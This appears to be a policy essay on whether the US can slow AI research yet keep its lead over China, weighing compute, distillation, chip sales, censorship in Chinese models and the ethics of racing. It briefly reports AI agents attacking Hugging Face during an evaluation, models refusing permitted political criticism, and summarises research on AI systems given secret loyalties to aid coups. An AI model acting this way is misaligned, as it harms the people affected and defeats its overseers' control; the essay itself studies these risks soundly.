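ChinaTalk takes its main estimate of how much distillation helps Chinese laboratories from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. IFP found that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Judging by how capability has grown with compute in the past, that should give the United States a lead of about 13 months. IFP thinks distillation closes about 6.5 months of that lead. The remaining 6.5 months are close to the gap Epoch measures, although the evidence on distillation is scarce.

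*Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (Parrack 2026), written for the research group Forethought, puts the American advantage at about nine to one. This ratio and the 16-to-one ratio seem to measure different things. ChinaTalk describes the 16-to-one ratio as a comparison of top laboratories, while Parrack compares the two countries. Both could be right if China has a larger share of the chips outside the top laboratories than inside them. However, sources describe the 16-to-one ratio inconsistently, and 80,000 Hours applies it to the countries as a whole. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* gives a ratio of only five to one.

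IFP's figures allow a rough estimate of how far a slowdown would set American laboratories back. They would have to halve their compute four times to lose their whole 16-fold advantage. If losing it would set them back 13 months, each halving would set them back about 3.25 months. The delay is this short because AI improves so quickly that 13 months of normal progress are worth as much as 16 times the compute.

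The table shows the lead in months. The last two columns make different guesses about how much of it distillation would recover.

| Research compute that American laboratories keep | Advantage over China | Lead from compute alone | If distillation recovers half | If distillation always recovers 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 16 times | 13 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Half | 8 times | 9.75 | 4.9 | 3.25 |
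| A quarter | 4 times | 6.5 | 3.25 | None |
| An eighth | 2 times | 3.25 | 1.6 | None |

On these figures, the United States could halve its research compute and stay ahead. Whether it could stay ahead with a quarter of its current research compute depends on how distillation works, and nobody has measured that well enough to know.

The calculation assumes that each halving of compute loses the same amount of time and that compute grows equally fast in both countries afterwards. If the United States froze its compute while China's doubled every year, it would lose another 3.25 months of its lead each year. The calculation also assumes that laboratories would give up useful and useless experiments alike, so it probably overstates the time lost. With Parrack's ratio of nine instead of 16, the lead from compute alone would start at about 10 months.

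Most proposed safety rules would take up far less than half of any developer's compute. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that concrete safety demands would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 percent. If that means losing 2 percent of research compute, the delay is about three days.

Parrack uses compute to estimate how fast a laboratory advances, rather than how far ahead it is. Some problems can't be divided among more machines, so a laboratory with 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart might do research only 1.9 times as fast. By this reasoning, an American laboratory that cut its research compute to the Chinese level would advance at the Chinese speed and keep its existing lead, whereas in the table equal compute would mean no lead.

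The disagreement is partly about timescale. Just after cutting its compute, a laboratory still has better models and knows things its competitors don't, but that advantage fades as competitors learn the same things. Parrack's method is probably the better guide to the first months of a slowdown, while the table is better for a slowdown that lasts years.

### Limiting research or delaying releases

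A government could slow AI research directly, by limiting the compute companies spend on it or the use of AI to automate it. Or it could let companies keep building models but require longer testing before each release. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, while longer testing would probably preserve the lead and might widen it.

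Suppose an American laboratory finishes a model on 1 January and releases it on 1 March, and a Chinese laboratory matches it on 1 October. Three more months of testing would move the American release to 1 June. The dates are made up, but they fit ChinaTalk's estimates of the gap.

| | No extra testing | Extra testing, if China learns from the released model | Extra testing, if China learns nothing from it |
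|---|---|---|---|
| American model finished | 1 January | 1 January | 1 January |
| American model released | 1 March | 1 June | 1 June |
| Chinese model matches it | 1 October | 1 January | 1 October |
| Gap between releases | 7 months | 7 months | 4 months |
| Gap since the American model was finished | 9 months | 12 months | 9 months |

If the Chinese laboratory has to copy the released model, it starts and finishes three months later, so the gap between releases doesn't change. If it works entirely alone, American customers have a shorter head start, but the American laboratory is still nine months ahead in what it can build. The truth is probably somewhere in between. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be only about 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow at all, so longer delays eventually stop helping.

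Delaying releases has a serious weakness as a safety policy, because it doesn't slow the growth of capability inside the laboratories. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during an internal evaluation. Amodei has proposed that companies wait before using a new model to build the next one. That would address the danger better, but it would also slow American research and so reduce the lead.

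Parrack argues that even limits on research might have little downside. OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, which a steadier pace might have avoided. Slowing down would also give laboratories time to protect their models, since a lead is worth very little if a spy can steal it overnight. Chips that aren't being used for research can run AI for companies and the armed forces.

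This last benefit could be large. Parrack calculates that if China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute as China left for everything else (8.5 units to 0.5). This assumes a single American project. If five competing laboratories each matched the Chinese effort, the ratio would fall to 13, which is still a large advantage. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) likewise treats total compute as America's real advantage, because it determines how widely a country can use AI as well as how good its best model is.

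### The case that a slowdown would lose the lead anyway

All these estimates come from a period when people did most of the research. If AI takes over that work, a few months could matter far more, especially if Chris Brose is right that a country that falls behind can never catch up. If China automated its research and doubled its speed while American rules kept American laboratories at their old speed, a nine-month lead would be gone in nine months. CNAS (2026) warns that Chinese developers are locking in the gains from distillation just as AI-assisted engineering may start to accelerate progress. MiniMax, one of the companies Anthropic accused, already claims that its M2.7 model helped with its own training.

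Automated research still needs chips, however, because the AI systems doing the research run on them. Researchers at Chinese laboratories told Hindustan Times that self-improvement may also depend on sophisticated infrastructure that companies relying on distillation won't have. These are reasons to expect the United States to automate AI research first if both countries race, but they are less reassuring if American law forbids its laboratories to automate research at all.

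China might also get more chips, or use its chips better. AI Futures Project thinks China could catch up or even lead by pooling its companies' chips in one project. But Hindustan Times reports that each American technology giant now has more advanced chips than all its Chinese competitors combined, so pooling alone might not be enough.

To increase its chip supply, China would have to make more of its own or get more from abroad. DeepSeek is rewriting its software to run on Huawei chips, but Huawei used Chinese-made memory in only about 16 percent of its 2026 AI chips. The United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. In one of Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028, Chinese companies catch up because Washington never closes the loopholes in its chip rules. If China's compute quadrupled relative to America's, the lead would shrink by 6.5 months even without a slowdown.

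Another objection is that American companies may stop distillation on their own, in which case longer testing before release would not set China back any further. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. If that reduction lasts, the case for delaying releases weakens, but the American lead should grow towards 13 months, leaving more room for limits on research. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that the lead could reach nine months.

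The protection from the new measures against copying may not last. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around them, and Chinese resellers offer access to Claude through foreign proxies. Companies also can't easily hide what a model does when it writes software, because many of its actions take place on the customer's computer. Chinese laboratories seem to have copied more in coding than in any other area.

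Blocking distillation could also help China in the long run. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* compares Chinese laboratories with Soviet engineers who were ordered to copy American chips exactly, which kept them permanently behind. If more Chinese companies had to follow ByteDance's example, they might fall back for a year or two and then become more independent competitors. A slowdown at that point would be riskier than one now.

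Finally, a slowdown could be hard to reverse. IFP supports preparing the option of pacing but thinks nobody should take the decision lightly, partly because "pacing" could cover so many different policies. It also worries that a political backlash against AI could produce badly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres. The government could lift a limit on how companies use chips they already own in a day, but data centres blocked by a ban would take much longer to build. This is a good argument for limits with a fixed end date. But the government would still have to notice in time that China was catching up, and a Chinese laboratory could keep its best model secret as easily as an American laboratory could.

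Nobody seems to know how large a lead would be enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington and getting no clear answer. Qian thinks fear of China persists whatever the measured gap because people keep citing other Chinese advantages, such as electricity, talent and data. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but without enough advanced chips it can't turn that power into compute. Of 100 leading Chinese-born researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. China could still surprise the United States, but these facts make it less likely to overtake during a slowdown of a few months.

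### Does Washington act as if every month counts?

A government that believed a few months would decide the race would try hard to keep chips away from its rival. The United States has done this in some ways. Since 2019, it and the Netherlands have blocked sales to China of the machines that make the most advanced chips, and in December 2024 the United States also banned sales of the fast memory that AI chips need. Enforcement can work. After Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began to require export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent.

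But for years the rules let Chinese companies rent the same chips they couldn't buy. Tencent made a deal to rent some from the American company Oracle. The Commerce Department's November 2026 restrictions partly targeted these rentals. Reports that month said the Chinese company Zhipu had already delayed new models because it had lost access to chips.

In January 2026 the United States also approved sales to China of Nvidia's H200, one of the company's best chips. David Sacks had argued that every month counts, but as the White House's AI chief he pushed to loosen the restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad. American chip makers did not need Chinese customers. Amazon says it won't have enough computing power to meet demand this year or next, so an American company would probably have bought any chip that Nvidia didn't sell to China.

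The earlier calculation provides a way to compare chip sales with safety delays. Doubling China's compute would shorten the American lead by 3.25 months, as much as halving American compute would. Increasing China's compute by about a third would shorten the lead as much as a six-week halt to American progress. Someone who thinks a six-week halt for safety work is too dangerous should therefore object to selling China enough chips for that increase.

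Supporters can answer that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and take customers away from Huawei. Beijing seems to have feared this, because it told its AI companies to hold off buying the H200 to protect China's own chip industry. The defence is reasonable, but it accepts a smaller American lead now in the hope of a weaker Chinese chip industry later, which makes sense only if the next few months won't decide the race.

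## Whether winning would protect the values it is meant to protect

People who want the United States to win the AI race usually explain why by describing China's government. The description can be accurate and still leave most of the case for racing unproved. Mateusz divides that case into four theses about a decisive strategic advantage:

| Thesis | Does a belief about China's values support it? |
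|---|---|
| An AI that gives a superpower a decisive advantage is possible in principle | No |
| Other things being equal, it would be good for the United States to gain that advantage first | In part |
| The United States can build such an AI soon enough to justify the investment | No |
| Trying to build it is still America's best option after its rivals have reacted | Only by making defeat more costly |

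Facts about the Chinese Communist Party are irrelevant to the first and third theses, which concern technology and resources. On the second, China's record supports only the claim that American dominance would be better than Chinese dominance, and it might be better still if nobody were dominant. On the fourth, a worse rival justifies taking a bigger risk to avoid defeat, but its values are not evidence of how big the risk is or how much racing reduces the chance of losing.

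Someone who fears Chinese dominance could be satisfied with a balance in which neither country can subdue the other. An advocate of racing can reply that no such balance will last once advanced AI exists, which may be right but is a claim about technology.

Mateusz also doubts that being much stronger is enough to impose one's values on another country without causing morally unacceptable harm. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and he counts all three wars as failures. Iraq is a doubtful example, since the invasion did remove Saddam Hussein's government for good. He also cites North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have stone-age tools and still drive visitors away. But India could overrun the island in a day if it didn't care how many islanders died, so Indian restraint is their main protection.

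The same restraint would limit an American victory. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the 1950s to keep its nuclear superiority, and equal restraint with AI would give China time to catch up. Attacking China to prevent this would mean protecting liberal values through what Mateusz calls the greatest act of aggression the United States has ever initiated. An advocate can answer that a lead in AI would also improve American defences, which the country could use without attacking anyone, but this requires a much smaller lead than dominance.

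### The Chinese state's record

There is strong evidence that China's government would misuse great power over people. In August 2022 the UN human rights office found credible allegations of torture in Xinjiang, the region where most Uyghurs live. It concluded that the arbitrary detention of Uyghurs and others "may constitute international crimes, in particular crimes against humanity", according to the UN's *China responsible for serious human rights violations in Xinjiang province*. These findings match what academics, journalists and rights groups had published since 2017, according to Human Rights Watch's *New UN Report Alleges Crimes Against Humanity* (2022).

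Surveillance technology was part of the repression. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a phone app that police in Xinjiang used, and found that it treated lawful habits, such as rarely using the front door, as suspicious. CIVICUS reports in *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026) that the Chinese government now uses AI at scale to censor and monitor the whole population, and that such tools are reaching other countries.

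Most of this record concerns people already under Beijing's control. But a decisive advantage could give Beijing power over everyone else too, and its treatment of the Uyghurs would then be alarming evidence of how it might use that power.

### State narratives in AI models

China's censorship also reaches its AI models. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer between 10 and 60 percent of the time. None of the five American models refused more than 3 percent of the time. Some Chinese answers were false. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

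The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so weaker technology can't fully explain it. ChatGLM, which came out before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, refused less often than the Chinese models released afterwards. Pan and Xu caution that their comparison doesn't prove that regulation caused the censorship. Still, regulation is the most likely explanation, because Chinese regulators audit companies' models for suitable answers to political questions.

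The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got similar results. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that Moonshot's model agreed with about 26 percent of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7 percent in English, and still fewer in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI's parent department has an interest in results that make Chinese models look bad, and its secretary used the DeepSeek study to announce that "American AI dominates". But Pan and Xu, who work at Stanford and Princeton, found the same pattern independently.

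American models also show Chinese state influence. For *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of a large public training dataset for text that the Chinese state had written or selected. They found it in more than 3.1 million documents, about 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. After they trained a small Meta model on 6,400 state-scripted news articles, its answers were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time.

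The researchers couldn't retrain commercial models, so they asked the models the same questions in Chinese and English. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, Claude Opus's answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English 88 percent of the time, and GPT-4o's was 84 percent of the time. The researchers think the state's influence on the models has so far been unintentional. Chinese text that the state did not influence might also be friendlier to China, which would explain part of the difference.

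Osmonbekov also describes tests in which Meta's independent Oversight Board asked ten models, nearly all American, for political criticism of various governments. On average, the models refused 34 percent of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14 percent of those about freer countries. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping but produced all five about Donald Trump. Two of the ten models refused none of the requests, so such refusals are avoidable. But an American company could still win the race with a model that tends to refuse requests to criticise Xi.

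### Would the system keep the regime's values?

All these tests concern models that mostly do what their developers want, which a superintelligence might not do. If Chinese developers lost control of one, the party's values would hardly matter, and the outcome would be about as bad as if Americans had lost control of theirs. The fear of Chinese values therefore applies only to a Chinese system that stays under control.

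Training a model to express certain values may not make it hold them. Rendall and colleagues explain that training rewards behaviour, and many different goals could produce the same behaviour. A Chinese model might praise the Communist Party only because praise earned a reward, and an American model might praise democracy for the same reason. Some writers hope that a sufficiently intelligent system would discover the right values. Philosophers dispute this, and a system that recognised those values might still not act on them.

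Censorship in today's Chinese models may be shallow. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the company CTGT trained a new model on answers from one of DeepSeek's models, and the censorship did not carry over. When asked about detention camps for Uyghurs, the DeepSeek model claimed there was no evidence of them, while the new model answered that the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". CTGT tested only one pair of models and doesn't know why the censorship disappeared. It also sells customised models, though it says it doesn't build them from Chinese ones.

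A Chinese superintelligence that stayed under control would serve whoever governed China, and governments change. South Korea and Taiwan were dictatorships until the late 1980s and are now democracies. China became much less repressive after Mao's death in 1976. It has since become more repressive again, and in 2018 it abolished presidential term limits.

Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that AI could make a dictatorship permanent. If he is right, a Chinese lead in AI would be much worse, because permanent party rule would do far more harm than 30 years of it. But AI that could do this in China could also make a dictatorship permanent in the United States.

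### Who would hold the power in the winning state?

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought examined this danger in a 2025 study, *AI-Enabled Coups*. In the past, anyone who wanted to seize power needed help from many soldiers and officials, who could refuse. In August 1991, a coup in Moscow collapsed partly because special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament. AI that could do the work of soldiers and officials would remove that protection.

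The study describes three ways this could happen. A head of state could openly replace people with AI systems that obey only the leader. Someone inside a laboratory could give widely used systems a secret loyalty, which later versions might inherit. Or a few people could keep the strongest systems to themselves and use them to plan a takeover, which would give them far better strategy and hacking than any opponent.

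The proposed remedies include training AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, having outsiders check for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the best systems. A race makes each of these harder, because checks take time and a government that fears Chinese spies will want to give access to as few people as possible. A single national project would also remove the rival American companies that might notice a plot.

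Rendall and colleagues make a similar point against Aschenbrenner, warning that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower "*internal* dictators". Mateusz adds that such power might corrupt the small group that held it, even if its members began with good intentions.

Advocates can reply that China has already concentrated power in one party, and largely in one man. In the United States a president or an executive who tried to seize power would still face courts, Congress and the press. Some also argue that Americans harmed by AI can at least go to court. Povolny (2025), in *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense*, answers that a president who ignores the courts would weaken that protection.

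The comparison still favours the United States, even after the recent decline in its institutions. Those institutions are much less certain to survive a race for absolute power. The Strategist's *‘AI safety’ needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse* (2025) criticises Silicon Valley's idea of AI safety for leaving out protection from governments. The article is about China, but the omission would matter just as much in a country that had won the race.

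### How bad must a Chinese lead be to justify racing?

A calculation with made-up numbers shows how these judgements interact. Suppose racing gives the United States an 80 percent chance of leading and an 85 percent chance of avoiding disaster, while restraint changes those chances to 60 and 95 percent. Suppose also that a safe American-led future is worth 1, a disaster 0, and a safe Chinese-led future 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity in the race models.

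- Racing is worth 0.85 × [0.8 + 0.2(1 − *e*)], or 0.85 − 0.17*e*.
- Restraint is worth 0.95 × [0.6 + 0.4(1 − *e*)], or 0.95 − 0.38*e*.

Racing is better only if 0.21*e* is more than 0.10, so *e* must exceed about 0.48. A person whose *e* is 0.48 would be indifferent between a guaranteed Chinese-led future and a gamble with a 48 percent chance of disaster and a 52 percent chance of an American-led future. If disaster means human extinction, many people who detest the Chinese government would refuse that gamble, though someone who expects permanent totalitarian rule might take it.

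The answer is very sensitive to the risk of racing:

| Chance that racing avoids disaster | Racing is better if *e* exceeds |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.25 |
| 85% | 0.48 |
| 80% | 0.68 |
| 75% | 0.87 |
| 70% | Never, unless a Chinese lead is worse than disaster |

Each five-point change in the risk moves the threshold by about 0.2, and nobody can estimate the risk to within five points. A government therefore can't use the calculation to decide what to do, but it shows that hatred of the rival isn't enough to settle the matter.

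The prospect of regime change lowers *e*. Suppose an American rates a Chinese-led future 0.2 if party rule is permanent and 1 if China becomes a free country. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the average rating is 0.6, so *e* is 0.4 and restraint is better in the original example. If the chance of China becoming free is only a quarter, *e* is 0.6 and racing is better.

Concentration of power has a larger effect. If the haste and secrecy of a race reduced the value of an American-led future from 1 to 0.9, and restraint did not, *e* would have to exceed 0.8 for racing to be better than restraint. If the value fell to 0.8, racing would be worse even for someone who thought a Chinese lead was as bad as a disaster.

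The example assumes that disaster is equally likely whichever country leads, which an advocate of racing should dispute. If Chinese laboratories are more careless than American ones, a Chinese lead is more dangerous than the example assumes, and the threshold falls.

### Is it right to take the risk for everyone?

The calculation includes only American preferences, but about 96 percent of the people a global disaster could kill live outside the United States. Nearly four in five live in neither the United States nor China, and nobody has asked them whether they accept the risk.

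An advocate can answer that restraint also imposes a risk on foreigners without their consent. In the example, it raises the chance of a safe Chinese-led future from 17 to 38 percent. No policy could win everybody's consent, and governments already endanger foreigners by burning coal and keeping nuclear weapons.

This is a fair reply, but it assumes that foreigners fear a Chinese lead as much as Americans do. Many people in Taiwan probably fear it more. Someone in Brazil who thought the two superpowers about equally bad would have an *e* near zero and would prefer the policy with the lower chance of disaster. The United States can't justify racing as a service to the world without finding out what the rest of the world wants.

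*Superintelligence Strategy* warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI because falling behind seemed worse. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, it compares this gamble to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". If several powers reasoned this way, the result would be "global Russian roulette".

The philosophers Bertrand Russell and Sidney Hook argued about the original slogan in 1958. Russell thought even communist rule of the whole world would be better than extinction, because a tyranny can end. Hook objected that saying so would encourage the Soviet Union to demand surrender. He thought being willing to risk war was the best way to avoid both war and defeat.

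Hook's argument works less well for AI. Nuclear deterrence succeeds when nobody carries out the threat, so a country can be willing to fight and never have to. A country that races to superintelligence risks losing control of it whether or not its rival backs down.

Russell's argument depends on tyranny being temporary, which Aschenbrenner doubts. A very high *e* might be justified for a permanent dictatorship. But anyone who assigns one is deciding for the dictatorship's future subjects that they would be better off dead, and most people who live under dictatorships today don't seem to think they would be.

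Some advocates say that China would build superintelligence anyway, so an American project would add no wrong. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice in 1973. A chemist who opposes chemical weapons is offered a job developing them, and he knows that a more zealous man will take it if he refuses. He could slow the work by accepting. Williams thought that even if accepting led to the better result, this did not settle whether the chemist should accept, because people have a special responsibility for what they themselves do.

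An elected government has more reason than a private chemist to judge by results, but the rival-threat argument works only if the American project replaces a more dangerous one. Suppose a Chinese project has a 20 percent chance of ending in disaster, and a careful American project with a 5 percent chance would finish first and make the Chinese one unnecessary. Building the American one would then reduce the danger. But if both projects go ahead and each has an independent 10 percent chance of disaster, the total risk is 19 percent, almost double the risk of one project alone. China could make the same argument, and each country's project would then help confirm the other's prediction that its rival will go ahead.

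### Harm to people of Chinese descent

Kerry McInerney, a researcher at Cambridge, argues that American talk of an AI arms race revives the racist idea of a "yellow peril", that Asia threatens Western civilisation. She calls the new version "Yellow Techno-Peril". Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, told Wall Street analysts in February 2025 that "we are at war with China". Povolny complains that such talk turns questions about how to govern AI into a clash of civilisations.

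A defender can fairly answer that criticising a government is different from criticising a people. Uyghurs, Hong Kong democrats and Chinese dissidents are among the party's main victims and its best-informed critics. Beijing's censorship also harms Chinese people abroad. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* warns that biased models can expose them to a kind of manipulation that once mostly reached people inside China.

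The distinction between a government and a people is sound, but advocates often don't keep to it. A danger that comes from the Chinese Communist Party could end when the party loses power. Attributing the danger to Chinese civilisation implies that no reform could ever end it, and makes Taiwan's democracy hard to explain. An advocate who needs only premise 2 does not need the claim about civilisation.

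American officials have blurred the distinction before. In 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative to combat economic espionage, which led to charges against several academics of Chinese descent. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2022, a year after his arrest. The department ended the programme the next month and admitted that the programme had created a harmful perception of bias.

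This harm probably wouldn't help the United States win, and it would matter even if it did. American AI depends heavily on researchers born in China, and nearly all the leading ones have so far chosen to stay. A campaign that treated them as suspects would give them a reason to leave, and some would join Chinese laboratories.
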